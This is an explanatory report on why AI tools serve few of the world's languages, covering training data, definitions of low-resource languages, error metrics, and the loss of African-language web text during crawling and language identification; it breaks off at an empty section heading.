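# Language bias in AI tools: why data is scarce for most languages, and what this means for localising AI

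## How a language gets into an AI tool, and how errors are counted

Language bias in AI tools is the difference in how well the same software serves speakers of different languages. Chatbots, translation programs, speech recognisers and programs that read scanned pages work well in only a few dozen of the world's more than 7,000 languages. Much of the difference comes from how engineers build these tools. They train a program on examples of a language, usually in enormous numbers, rather than writing the language's rules into it. Training adjusts the program until its output resembles the examples. Where examples are few, the tool makes more mistakes or leaves the language out. Aid organisations (NGOs and UN agencies) run into this when they want to advise people, or take their complaints, in the language those people speak at home.

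### Four tools and the data behind them

A chatbot runs on a language model, which the widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In the book's example, the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and other words less. To write, the model picks a word, adds it to the text and predicts again.

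The first and largest stage of training, pretraining, consists entirely of this prediction. The program works through a corpus, a large collection of text, and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next word. The training procedure then computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the program gave the word that actually came next, and adjusts the program's internal numbers, its weights, to shrink the penalty. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 if the program gave the right word a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave it 0.01. Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer is the next word in it, but pretraining needs a great deal of text. Most of it comes from the web, often through Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes snapshots of billions of pages. Dolma, an open English corpus, contains three trillion tokens.

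Tokens are the units in which a model reads and writes, and they are usually smaller than words (Mueller 2026, *Words, Morphemes, and Characters*). Before pretraining, software builds the list of tokens by counting which strings of letters recur in a sample of text. In an example from the lecture notes for Columbia University's *COMS 4705*, "undoubtedly" is long but common enough to get its own token, while "beeaaaach" is split into pieces. In the extreme, a word is split into single characters or bytes. If a language hardly occurs in the sample, even its everyday words are split into fragments. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which describes a translation system for 1,600 languages, lists poor token coverage of rare scripts as a likely reason why the system translates a few languages badly despite having plenty of data for them.

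A newly pretrained model has been trained to continue text, not to answer questions. Engineers then train it on instructions paired with good responses, and after that on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. Training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples is called fine-tuning. When the examples are plain text, such as text in a new language, this is usually called continued pretraining, because the model is trained as if the new text came at the end of the original corpus.

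Fine-tuning for a particular task usually needs labelled data, meaning examples to which people have added the right answer, and labelling takes time. *Low-resource High-Impact* (Artemova, Burchell and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on building such data, gives a budget for labelling 1,000 short texts by emotion. With 100 control items added to catch careless work, and five people judging each item, this requires 5,500 judgements.

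**Speech recognition** turns a recording into text. Software cuts the sound into short overlapping slices, one every 10 milliseconds. The model's encoder converts the slices into numbers, and its decoder turns those numbers into letters or tokens. The training data is transcribed audio, measured in hours. Volunteers record themselves reading sentences aloud for Common Voice, which Jurafsky and Martin put at 33,150 hours in 133 languages. FLEURS, another public collection, has about 12 hours for each of 102 languages. OpenAI trained its Whisper recogniser on 680,000 hours. Some systems need fewer transcripts because they are pretrained on untranscribed recordings and then fine-tuned on a smaller transcribed set. The kind of speech matters as much as the number of hours. Reading aloud is much easier to recognise than two people talking, so a corpus of read sentences is poor training for a telephone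 hotline.

**Machine translation** needs parallel text, meaning sentences paired with their translations. The proceedings of the European Parliament are a classic source, since professional translators produced every version. Engineers can also mine pairs from separate texts in two languages. A model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists, and the engineers keep pairs whose similarity passes a threshold. "I eat an apple" should come out closer to "Ich esse einen Apfel" than "I eat a pear" does. Mining requires a model that already handles both languages. Artemova and colleagues report that none of the three ready-made models they considered covered Lower Sorbian, an endangered Slavic language of Germany. For many languages, the Bible is the only sizeable parallel text. *Omnilingual MT* draws on Bible translations in about 1,600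 languages, and a system trained on little else will translate religious text better than, for example, vaccination schedules.

**OCR** (optical character recognition) turns an image of a page into text. Its training data consists of page images with exact transcriptions. Older systems find the lines on a page and then recognise the characters in each line. Newer ones usually start from a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, and fine-tune it to write out the page's contents token by token. Typing up old pages by hand is slow, so engineers also make synthetic data by rendering existing digital text as images in many fonts. That works for any language with digital text and a suitable font, though it helps less with handwriting. A vision-language model writes by predicting the next token, so it depends on raw text in the language as well as on images.

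### What "low-resource" means

Researchers call a language low-resource when it has little usable digital text, speech or annotation for building AI tools. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (2025) gives Chichewa, Inuktitut and Guarani as examples. Chichewa, a main language of Malawi, has millions of speakers, while Inuktitut, spoken in the Canadian Arctic, has tens of thousands.

So the term does not mean "few speakers". *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) opens by comparing two unnamed languages, X and Y, each the official language of a country. X had about 29 million native speakers, two million Wikipedia articles and 69 entries in the two main catalogues of language data, while Y had about 18 million speakers, 5,500 articles and two entries. The paper sorted some 2,500 languages into six classes by how much labelled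 and unlabelled data each had, and this classification was the field's standard for years.

| Class | Name | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | Cherokee, Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | Zulu, Lao | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | Indonesian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
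| 4 | The Underdogs | Russian, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | The Winners | English, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

*MLAIRE* (2026), a protocol for testing multilingual search, still uses these classes and treats 0 to 2 as low-resource. By that definition, the 2020 table lists 2.3 billion speakers of low-resource languages, nearly as many as speak the seven "winners".

Languages with more speakers tend to have more data, but the link is loose. Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, scored 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 on six kinds of resource, including corpora, models, test sets and dictionaries. The rank correlation between score and number of speakers was 0.46, where 1 would mean that the two orderings match perfectly. Basque and Welsh score far above what their size would suggest, which the paper credits to the work of institutions and communities. Malay, with about 250 million speakers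 in the broad sense of the name, scores 24, partly because dataset builders file most text from the Malay–Indonesian continuum under the code for Indonesian, which ranks eleventh in the world. *ABAQUS* also used a language model to search the titles and abstracts of 80,314 research papers, and found 1,073 languages labelled "low-resource" or something similar, with anywhere from a few hundred to over a billion speakers.

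In 2020, Joshi and colleagues measured unlabelled text by counting Wikipedia pages, but later papers propose other measures. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) argues that the amount of text in Common Crawl is a better guide, provided software has identified the language correctly. *BYOL* (2026), which presents a method for bringing new languages into models, objects that the six classes predate today's large language models. It instead sorts languages by words of web text, with up to 5 million counted as extremely low, up to 2 billion as low and up to 100 billion as middling. For translation, *Omnilingual MT* counts parallel sentences and sets its thresholds where measured quality clearly changes, at about 40,000 pairs (roughly a Bible plus one more source) and about a million. It also found that some languages with under a thousand pairs translate well, probably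 because they closely resemble a well-supported language.

These schemes disagree even about well-known languages. Hindi, Korean and Turkish are high-resource in *MLAIRE* but mid-resource in *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*. Basque is on *MLAIRE*'s high-resource list, but Massoud and Ahmadi cite a 2025 paper that calls it low-resource. Anyone planning a tool needs to know what a label is based on before it is of much use. Languages in the same class can also differ widely. In Massoud and Ahmadi's comparison, the languages in Joshi's class 0 score anywhere from 0 to 60. About 47% of them have at least one digital resource, 41% have only a grammar or dictionary, and 12% have nothing.

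*The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) goes further, arguing that "low-resource" covers several different shortages, only some of which more data would fix. It is based on a close reading of 150 papers from 2017 to 2023, a sample too small for firm percentages but large enough to show how loosely researchers use the term. Some papers use it to mean political and economic exclusion, where a language has no place in schools, government or the media. Others mean a lack of people or devices, such as speakers, linguists, programmers or phones. A third group means missing products, such as a standard spelling, a dictionary, labelled data or basic software. All of these also involve agency, the say that a community has over what anyone builds in its language.

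Cherokee and Greenlandic, both in Joshi's class 1, show why the distinction matters in practice. Cherokee is endangered, with about 2,000 speakers among 300,000 Cherokee people, yet it has better digital support than Greenlandic. Greenlandic has about 50,000 speakers, state support and a place in schools, so collecting more digital text is a sensible project. For Cherokee, more data would not produce more speakers. A community's agency can also limit the use of existing data. In one project on Kanien'kéha, the Mohawk language, researchers had 24 hours of recordings, but community members told them it would be inappropriate to use the voices of people who had died, which left 3.46 hours. The community considered this the right result, though it was a loss when measured in hours.

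CLEAR Global, a nonprofit that works on language in humanitarian aid, gives a more recent reason to use the term "low-resource" precisely. Investment has produced substantial resources for a small set of African languages, so the differences among "low-resource" languages now matter more to funders than the difference between those languages and English.

### Counting errors

Most tests of speech recognition and OCR compare the tool's output with a correct text that a person made. Software finds the smallest number of changes that would turn one into the other. It counts substitutions (*S*, a wrong word), deletions (*D*, a missing word) and insertions (*I*, an added word), and divides by the number of words *N* in the correct text. The result is the word error rate, or WER:

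$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Character error rate (CER) applies the same formula to characters. It is the usual choice for OCR and for languages, such as Mandarin, that are written without spaces between words.

A speaker says a ten-word sentence, "Please do not drink the water from the old well," and a recogniser writes "Please do not drink water from the cold well." It has deleted "the" and substituted "cold" for "old", so the WER is (1 + 1 + 0) / 10, or 20%. If it had written "Please do drink the water from the cold well," the warning would be reversed, but the WER would still be 20%. The CER is also the same for both versions, because "not" and "the" have three letters each. Counting spaces, each version has 5 character errors in 47, or 10.6%. Jurafsky and Martin note that researchers broadly agree a measure should give important words more weight, but have never settled on one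 that suits every use.

WER can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors. If a caller says "yes" and the machine writes "yes it is", the rate is 200%. Spelling conventions also affect the score, so testers normally standardise things like numbers and contractions first. This step is harder in some languages. CLEAR Global found Kikuyu transcripts in which letters like "ũ" were sometimes stored as one computer character and sometimes as two. The forms look identical on a screen, but without standardisation the mismatches would be counted as errors.

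Word error rates are also hard to compare across languages, because some languages put more information into a single word. In Swahili, *ninasoma* means "I am reading" and *anasoma* means "she is reading". Transcribing *ninasoma* as *anasoma* gives a word error rate of 100% but a character error rate of only 25%. The same mistake in English gets two of three words wrong.

Translation needs a different score, since a sentence has many good translations and counting edits against one of them would be harsh. A common measure is chrF, which Maja Popović introduced in 2015. It compares overlapping sequences of characters, usually of every length from one to six. Precision (*P*) is the share of the output's sequences that also occur in the reference translation, and recall (*R*) is the share of the reference's sequences that occur in the output, each averaged over the lengths. The score combines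 them:

$$\text{chrF}_\beta = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{P \cdot R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

The setting β is often 2, which gives recall more weight. With three-letter sequences only, and *ninasoma* as the reference, the output *anasoma* shares four sequences (*nas*, *aso*, *som*, *oma*). Precision is 4/5, recall is 4/6 and the score is 0.69. A measure that matched whole words would give zero. Machine Translate, a reference site, recommends chrF for this reason in languages where one word takes many forms. However, the translation has the wrong subject and still scores 0.69. *Omnilingual MT* criticises chrF++, a variant that also counts whole words, for similarly failing to capture whether a translation preserves the meaning.

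All three scores require a correct text to compare with, which is one more kind of data a language needs. Only 210 of the 8,168 languages appear in any of the nine multilingual test sets that Massoud and Ahmadi checked.

### Two meanings of localisation

To a software company, localisation means adapting a tool to its users' language, channels and circumstances. Translating the menus is only a small part of this. A health service may also need voice messages where many people don't read, the local word for a fever, or the name people use for the clinic.

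Humanitarian agencies also use "localisation" to mean moving money and decisions from international bodies to local organisations, which is more clearly called aid localisation. Either kind of localisation can happen without the other. An agency in Geneva can localise a tool while keeping control of it, for example by commissioning a chatbot in Kanuri, hosting it abroad and switching it off when the grant ends. A Nigerian organisation can hold its own budget and choose its own software, but use only software in English. An agency does some of both when it pays a local group to record and transcribe speech and leaves the group in control of the recordings.

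## Why so few languages have the data

Developers publish most freely available models and datasets on one website, Hugging Face, where they can tag each item with the languages it covers. The tags roughly show which languages developers have worked on. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the University of Cambridge, counted the models and datasets for 6,003 languages, living or extinct, each with at least one documented word and a known location. The counts came from archived copies of Hugging Face's language listings from December of each year from 2020 to 2025. To check that one website could represent the whole field, the team compared these counts with the number of research papers on each language.

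### A few languages at the top

When the team ranked languages from most models to fewest, the counts followed a power law:

$$x(k) = \frac{C}{k^{\alpha}}$$

Here *x* is the number of models for the language at rank *k*, *C* is a constant, and α sets how fast *x* falls as *k* rises. If α is 1, the second language has half as many models as the first, and the tenth has a tenth as many. A single value of α did not fit the model counts well, so the team fitted two: 0.89 for ranks up to about 116, and 1.69 for ranks beyond that. The number of models therefore falls by a factor of about 1.9 between ranks 20 and 40, and by about 3.2 between ranks 200 and 400.

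The language at the bend is Maithili, spoken in India and Nepal. Nearly all the languages above it are official languages of states or international bodies, used by schools, ministries and publishers. Occhini and colleagues conclude that the bend separates languages with institutional support from those without it. They found the bend statistically and then looked at which languages lay on each side, so their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

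They also summarised the inequality with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. It takes the average gap between every pair of languages and divides it by twice the average number of models:

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

The result is 0 if every language has the same number and approaches 1 if a single language has everything. For the Hugging Face counts it was 0.910. You would get the same value if 9% of the languages shared all the models equally and the other 91% had none, though the real distribution is less tidy.

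The coefficient of 0.910 understates the inequality, because one multilingual model can list hundreds of languages and add one to the total for each, which makes the lowest-ranked languages look better supplied than they are. When the team counted only resources that cover a single language, the coefficient rose to 0.966, the value it would have if 3.4% of languages shared all the resources equally and the rest had none. Test sets are also scarce. The team searched research papers for them and found that the chance of a language having even one drops below half at rank 196, though the search was strict and probably missed some.

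The gap between languages in the number of models is growing. English gained as many as 50,000 models in one year, while languages near the bottom, such as Wolaytta in Ethiopia and Kuanyama in Namibia and Angola, gained about four a year on average. The gap would grow even if every language's total rose at the same percentage rate, so these figures alone don't prove that shares are becoming more unequal. However, English now has about ten times as many models as the fitted curve predicts, which is harder to explain by equal growth rates.

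Occhini and colleagues caution that a model's presence on Hugging Face shows that somebody worked on a language, not that the model performs well in it. Developers can list a language that their model handles badly, which critics call "representation washing", so an agency that finds three models listed for Kanuri would still need to test them. The counts also leave out closed commercial models.

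### Speaker numbers explain little

Languages with more speakers tend to have more models, but the relationship is weak. The team compared the logarithms of both numbers for the 1,732 languages that had at least one model. The R² was 0.304, meaning that speaker numbers account for about 30% of the variation in model numbers. The slope was 0.312, so a language with ten times as many speakers has on average only about twice as many models. Leaving out the 20 most-spoken languages lowered R² to 0.263. Massoud and Ahmadi also found a weak rank correlation, using a different set of resources.

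The languages with more models than expected for their number of speakers are overwhelmingly European, and they include Latin, Ancient Greek and Old English. Breton, which has about 200,000 speakers in France, has as many models as Igbo, which has about 31 million speakers, mostly in Nigeria. Nigerian Pidgin has about 85 million speakers and 10 models, and Chittagonian, in Bangladesh, has about 13 million speakers and one model.

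### Languages that people speak more than they write

Omniglot, an online encyclopedia of writing systems, cites counts of 4,065 languages with a written form and 917 that nobody writes. Many of the 4,065 are rarely written, or have few speakers who can read them. Such languages may still be healthy. According to *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025), about 2,000 languages, 27% of the world's languages, are in vigorous use but have almost no digital presence.

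People now write many of these languages on social media and in messages, so it is increasingly out of date to call them unwritten. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026) gives examples ranging from Luxembourgish to the Zapotec languages of Mexico. Little of this writing reaches a training corpus, because privacy rules and platforms' contracts restrict what researchers can collect. Researchers instead rely on Wikipedia, news and the Bible, which have little or no text in these languages.

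*Breaking the Barriers of Text-Hungry and Audio-Deficient AI* (2025) disputes the assumption that an oral language must be low-resource, since its speakers may produce plenty of audio. But most voice tools transcribe what a person says, translate the transcript and then read the translation aloud, so they fail at the first step for a language with no agreed written form. Part of the scarcity therefore comes from how engineers chose to build the tools. Systems that translate speech directly into speech would make the recordings more useful, but someone would still have to collect them.

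### The language of school and government

States produce a great deal of text, such as laws, textbooks, exam papers and court records, in the languages they govern in. Ethnologue's *Language Development* lists 486 of 7,164 living languages, or 7%, as sustained by institutions beyond the home and community.

In much of Africa the language of government is a colonial one. *Where Are We?* (Adebara, Toyin and colleagues, 2025) compares official policies across the continent. Nigeria governs in English and recognises three of its 512 Indigenous languages, at regional level. Ghana also governs in English and recognises ten of its 73 for institutional use. In Tanzania, Swahili is the only one of 118 Indigenous languages with official status. Recognition can also be mostly symbolic. Swahili is an official language of the African Union, but the Union's website and official documents are in English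 and French. Schools that use Indigenous languages usually do so only in early childhood, and major newspapers mostly publish in English, French or Portuguese.

The same team gathered the public datasets they could find for African languages. The 30 datasets covered 517 languages, but only 45 of these appeared in more than one. The other 472 appeared only in a dataset for language identification, which is used to train software to recognise the language of a text and is little use for anything else. Amharic, long the language of government in Ethiopia, appeared in 11 datasets, the most of any language, followed by Yorùbá with ten and Hausa with nine. Most of the 45 have official status or are the main language of their country.

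That pattern fits the policy explanation, but it doesn't separate policy from size, since official languages tend to be big. A regression by Occhini and colleagues offers a partial check. It tested several possible predictors of the number of models, and institutional status was not significant. The four significant predictors were the existence of a Bible translation, which had the largest coefficient, the number of speakers, and the amounts of parallel text and of speech data. I suspect official status matters mainly because it leads to more text, but the regression cannot show this.

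Small European languages make a better test, because their number of speakers cannot explain how well technology serves them. Inari Saami and North Saami, spoken in the far north of Europe, are among the least-spoken languages with high model counts, which Occhini and colleagues attribute to the European Union's support for minority languages. Irish is endangered but has good digital tools because the state pays for them, while Taiwanese Hokkien has few despite its tens of millions of speakers.

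Governments and developers also tend to favour a standard variety over the one people use at home. More than 90% of Moroccans speak Darija (Moroccan Arabic), and the country has the connections and skills to support tools in it. Developers have mostly built for Modern Standard Arabic instead because they consider it useful in more places.

### Unsettled spelling and missing keyboards

Where schools don't teach a language, its speakers often have no agreed way to spell it. If writers spell a word in three ways, software treats the spellings as three different words and has fewer examples of each. Spelling differences also distort error rates, and CLEAR Global reports that there is still no common way to account for them when testing tools. Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025), who built a speech recogniser for more than 1,600 languages, point out in *Omnilingual ASR* that teams collecting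 speech may have to design spelling rules before they can transcribe anything. These reports come from people who have done the work, but they don't measure how much of the overall data shortage comes from spelling.

Typing can be an obstacle too. A computer can store a script only if Unicode, the international standard for digital characters, has assigned codes to its letters. According to *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), 118 of 300 documented writing systems have no codes. Another 25, including Adlam, a modern alphabet for Fulani, have codes but no tokens of their own in any tokeniser tested, so a model has to handle them byte by byte. Only 29 of the 300 have full support, including OCR, translation and ways of typing. These proportions overstate the problem for living speakers, because only 158 of the 300 scripts are still in use and many low-resource languages use Latin letters.

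After encoding come fonts, keyboards, spell-checkers and the rest. Pava, Mullaney and colleagues (2026), in *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?*, a Stanford white paper, group languages by how many such tools they have:

| Level of support | What exists | Languages | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential | No sign of digital support | 3,996 | Muruwari |
| Emerging | Some digital content or encoding | 3,304 | Naxi, Kunwinjku |
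| Ascending | Some spell-checking, localised tools or translation | 401 | Hokkien, South Sámi |
| Vital | Several of these tools and some speech processing | 95 | Basque, Māori, Urdu |
| Thriving | All of these and virtual assistants | 33 | English, Chinese, Latin |

A language can have data without good tools, or good tools without much data. Mongolian has sizeable corpora, but software support for its traditional script remains incomplete and inconsistent. Welsh has modest corpora but good software, because the government paid for it.

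### Dictionaries on library shelves

For many languages, the best existing resource is a book, usually a grammar or a dictionary. CLEAR Global searched for such books on African languages with the linguist Martin Benjamin and XRI Global, a language-technology group, and catalogued them with help from more than 200 contributors.

Many good dictionaries and grammars exist only in print. Libraries will often lend them, and many are out of copyright, so the obstacle is the cost of scanning and processing them systematically. Others are available as scanned PDFs, but the layout of old dictionaries varies too much for software to extract the entries reliably. CLEAR Global concluded that having trained people retype them is the most dependable method. Still others are behind paywalls or expensive to buy.

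A retyped grammar may also be less useful than it looks. When XRI Global used grammar books to improve machine translation, the translated example sentences helped more than the full text, in every language tested and on every measure. A funder with a limited budget should probably have the example sentences typed up first.

### Internet access

People who are offline write nothing that a web crawler can collect. According to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*, published in August 2026, English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, while languages spoken mainly in poorer countries have few, even those with hundreds of millions of speakers.

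Occhini and colleagues tried to separate the effect of poor internet connections from the effect of missing text. They assembled 24 measures for each language and found two groups of measures that rise and fall together. One group contained internet use, education and general development, and the other contained AI resources such as web text, datasets and active Wikipedia users. The two groups were only weakly related, and each helped to predict how many models a language has, with similar coefficients (0.215 for the first and 0.229 for the second).

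Living conditions therefore matter in addition to text. The result is weaker evidence about internet access itself, because the first group combines it with income and schooling. The measures are also coarse. Internet use is a national figure, so a language spoken in remote villages gets the same value as the language of the capital.

Good internet connections are not enough to ensure that a country's languages have models. By the same team's count, 14.7% of Nigeria's languages have at least one model, against 14% in the United States and 6.8% in Australia. The American and Australian languages without models are mostly tiny, averaging around 50 speakers, and both countries could easily afford to support them but have not.

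### A score for readiness

The Cambridge team turned these measures into EQUATE, an index of how feasible it would be to build AI tools for each language. It has three parts: AI resources, digital infrastructure, and social and economic conditions. The score is roughly

$$S = (G_{\text{AI}} \cdot G_{\text{infrastructure}} \cdot G_{\text{socioeconomic}})^{1/3} \times P$$

where each *G* combines the measures for one part and *P* is a penalty for missing yes-or-no items, such as a national cybersecurity law. Multiplying the parts stops a strong one from hiding a weak one. A language that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.43 before the penalty, whereas a simple average would give it 0.63. To set the weights within each part, the team asked experts to rank the factors, and 48 responses came back, most of them from universities and laboratories in Europe and North America. Each of the two surveys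 had one respondent based in Africa.

By this index, more than a thousand languages beyond those already well served have the foundations for language technology. Of these, 597, mostly in Africa and Asia, have fewer than three models. Some have web text or a Bible, and others have grammars, archives of recordings or community preservation projects. The index is useful for finding places to look, but individual scores may be inaccurate because the team filled gaps in the data with averages from neighbouring regions or from countries at a similar level of development. A high score also doesn't mean that speakers want these tools, a question Occhini and colleagues say only the speakers can answer.

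### Who would pay for it

Money is presumably part of the reason almost nobody builds for the 597 languages that are ready. *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* (2021) compared the number of research papers on each language with its number of users and their approximate GDP. Economic power appeared to drive development more than the number of users did, though this result was preliminary. The Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, warns that private companies, despite their optimism about what AI could do for the world's poorest people, may not reach them quickly enough.

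Building a dataset from scratch is also expensive. Keren and colleagues describe having to recruit speakers, settle spelling and make good recordings in places with little infrastructure, all for a dataset that will still be small. University researchers are discouraged from this work because their field rewards higher scores on well-known tests. Better recognition of a small language hardly changes those scores, so the work is harder to publish. Companies hesitate to release a poor tool under their own name, even where no other tool exists.

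Money doesn't explain everything, however. In May 2013, Microsoft released a translator for Klingon, a language invented for *Star Trek*. Somali and Igbo had no machine translation at the time, according to Occhini and colleagues. Latin and Esperanto do well for similar reasons, as they have clean, convenient texts and researchers like working on them. This is mildly encouraging, since interest is easier to shift than markets. Some governments are trying to create that interest. *Africa's AI challenge* (Barker, 2026) reports that Togo has asked its citizens to contribute texts, recordings and translations.

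### Data attracts models, and models attract data

These causes reinforce one another. Someone whose phone has no keyboard or spell-checker for her language is likely to write in English or French instead. Adebara and colleagues describe African social media users mixing in a dominant language for this reason. The web then holds less text in her language, software mislabels some of that text, and developers find little to work with. According to Pava and colleagues, data is hard to create without tools, and the development of tools stalls when data is lacking.

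A developer who wants to build something quickly chooses a language that already has models to adapt, datasets to train on and tests to report results on. What they build gives the next developer one more reason to choose the same language. The Hugging Face snapshots fit this account, since the same languages are at the top year after year.

They would also fit a simpler explanation, in which rich states keep supporting their languages and nobody supports the rest. Occhini and colleagues could not separate the two. They had to drop the number of datasets from their regression because it moved too closely with the other predictors, and the snapshots don't show whether a language's data or its models came first. The difference matters for policy because a one-off investment in data might start the cycle for a new language, but if steady institutional support is the main cause, the gains could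 fade when the grant ends. Irish, Welsh and the Saami languages have all had long-term support, so they can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

### When speakers also know a bigger language

One objection is that the problem is small because most speakers of small languages also know a larger one, so a farmer without a chatbot in her first language can use one in Swahili or French. The objection has some merit. Occhini and colleagues agree that most populations use several languages for different purposes, and CLEAR Global calls switching between languages the norm in African speech and writing. The objection is strong for Breton, since practically all Breton speakers also speak French. If anything, this suggests that developers have put their effort where speakers need it least for getting information.

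It is much weaker where people learn the dominant language mainly at school. UNESCO estimates that 40% of the world's population lacks access to education in a language they speak or understand. Some of these people will have picked up the national language at work or in the market, so the figure doesn't measure how many cannot use a French chatbot. But it does suggest that a national language won't reach everyone. The people it misses are likely to have left school early or never gone, and many would struggle with a text chatbot in any language. Someone who knows enough French to sell vegetables may also not know enough to follow instructions for a child's medicine.

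Relying on the larger language also has a longer-term drawback. Keren and colleagues warn that younger speakers may turn to whichever language has the digital tools, which would weaken the smaller language and make the sceptic's claim truer with each generation.

It is hard to find out how many people speak only a poorly served language. The Cambridge team counted first- and second-language speakers together because separate figures do not exist for most languages, and because many children grow up with more than one language. Their totals therefore don't show how many people speak no other language. For a single district or refugee camp, an aid agency can get a better answer by asking people which languages they understand and whether they can read them.

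## How text that exists is lost on the way to a training set

People publish online in African languages such as Chichewa and Hausa, but much of what they write never reaches a training corpus. A crawler, a program that follows links and downloads pages, first has to find the page. Other software then estimates the page's language and quality, checks whether it duplicates other pages, and sometimes looks for a licence. A page can drop out at any of these steps, usually without anyone noticing.

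Data Science for Social Impact's *AfirkaLLM Part 1* (2026) describes how a research lab at the University of Pretoria ran into these losses while collecting text for models in 40 African languages. Like most corpus builders, the lab relied heavily on Common Crawl, where only 0.057% of pages are in an African language. Bosnian alone had 0.056% in September 2025, according to Vaughan's *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (2025). English has 42%. The African figure covers only the 28 languages that Common Crawl's software can recognise, so the true share may be higher, but it could also be lower if some pages are wrongly labelled as African.

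### Finding and downloading the page

Common Crawl has no complete map of the web, so each month its crawler starts from a list of known sites, called seeds, and follows links outward. In one earlier crawl, it followed links at most six steps from the homepages of the top 60 million hosts and domains. The crawler will miss Hausa bulletins posted by a radio station in Kano if no site within reach links to them.

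Speakers can fix this by supplying seeds. The Pretoria lab recruited 85 volunteers in 19 countries, who contributed 700 addresses in 34 languages. The next crawl collected 28.75 million pages from 15,561 domains and contained 343,000 more African-language pages than the previous one. Pages in Setswana rose by 279% and in Luganda by 160%. The total increase is only about 1% of the pages collected, so most pages on the newly reached sites were presumably in English, French or languages the software could not recognise.

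The seeds probably helped, but it is hard to say how much. In the post *African languages just hit their highest-ever representation on the web!!!* (2026), a University of Pretoria researcher expresses only a belief that such projects contributed. The post also puts the new share 18.5% above the previous record, which must therefore have been about 0.048%. If the crawl was about as large as Common Crawl's October 2026 release of 2.16 billion pages, the extra 343,000 pages raised the share from about 0.041%. About two-fifths of the gain would then only have recovered share lost since the previous record.

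A site that the crawler already knows may still be missing from a given crawl. Common Crawl's *Turning 30,000 Arabic Domains Into a Better Crawl* (2026) describes a list of sites that researchers in Qatar took from 80 older crawls and donated as starting points for new ones. After removing poor sites, Common Crawl looked for the remaining 19,001 in its three latest crawls and found only 46% of them. Arabic has enough sites to absorb such gaps, but a language with a few dozen sites could have most of its text missing from crawls for months.

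Common Crawl obeys instructions that site owners post for crawlers, so it doesn't collect text from publishers who opt out. It also cuts off files above a size limit, which was 1 mebibyte until March 2025 and has been 5 mebibytes since. A Chichewa textbook posted as one long file could lose its later chapters.

### Guessing the language

Every downloaded page gets an automatic language label, and corpus builders use the labels to select text. The Pretoria lab gives the examples of a Hausa page labelled as Arabic and a Chichewa forum post labelled as English, both of which are lost to anyone collecting text in those languages. Hausa has a traditional spelling in Arabic script, which may explain the first error.

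Since 2018, Common Crawl has labelled the language of its pages with CLD2, an older program that can identify 160 languages but not Chokwe, which is spoken in Angola and neighbouring countries. Other identifiers cover far more languages but run more slowly. Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026), in *CommonLID*, timed several on the same laptop. CLD2 labelled 43,735 sentences a second. GlotLID, which covers 1,868 languages, labelled 3,127, and AfroLID, which specialises in African languages, labelled 66. Labelling one sentence per page of the October 2026 crawl would take that laptop about 14 hours with CLD2, 8 days with GlotLID and a year with AfroLID. Faster hardware would shorten all three times, but the differences help explain why a crawler's operator might prefer a small, quick program.

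Ortiz Suarez and colleagues built CommonLID to measure how accurately language identifiers label real web text, because earlier tests mostly used clean, professionally translated sentences. Native speakers labelled 373,230 lines from the web in 109 languages and dialects. The score is F1, which combines precision and recall by the same formula as chrF, with β set to 1. For Hausa, precision is the share of lines labelled Hausa that are Hausa, and recall is the share of Hausa lines that are labelled Hausa.

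The team averaged F1 over languages, so each language counts equally. GlotLID scored highest over the whole set, with 60 out of 100, and scored 69 on the languages it covers. It had scored 94 on a set of clean translated sentences. CLD2 did better than GlotLID on the languages it covers, with 79, but it covers only 68 of the 109.

These scores may still be too high. Volunteers could not search billions of pages for a rare language, so they checked pages that existing identifiers had picked out. Pages those programs missed entirely had little chance of entering the test. The test set also has 16,455 lines of Hausa but only four of Zulu and none of Chichewa, so it cannot show how often identifiers fail to recognise Chichewa pages.

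Large general-purpose models are less accurate than these small programs at identifying African languages. On African-language samples pooled from CommonLID and other test sets, GPT-5 scored 66.6 and GlotLID, a dedicated identifier, scored 90.6. On 76 better-covered languages, GPT-5 was less than two points behind. The Pretoria lab reports the gap of about 24 points as a result on CommonLID, but the paper's figure is for African languages in the pooled sample.

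Kwon, Elmadany and Abdul-Mageed (2026) tested newer models on 640 African languages in *AfroScope*. The best of these, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 47, against 69 for GlotLID and 98 for their own identifier. The 98 is inflated because the training and test sentences came from the same sources. On translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the best version of their identifier scored 78.

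Smaller tools are improving too. In April 2026, the AI company Pleias and the mobile network operators' association GSMA released CommonLingua, a free language identifier that covers 334 languages, 61 of them African. According to TechAfrica News' *Pleias and GSMA Launch CommonLingua* (2026), it labels 83% of CommonLID lines correctly and has an F1 of 79, more than 10 points above the leading alternatives under comparable conditions. It fits in 8 megabytes and handles up to 3,000 texts a second on one graphics processor. An agency could run it on an ordinary computer to sort incoming messages by language.

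### Why related languages suffer most

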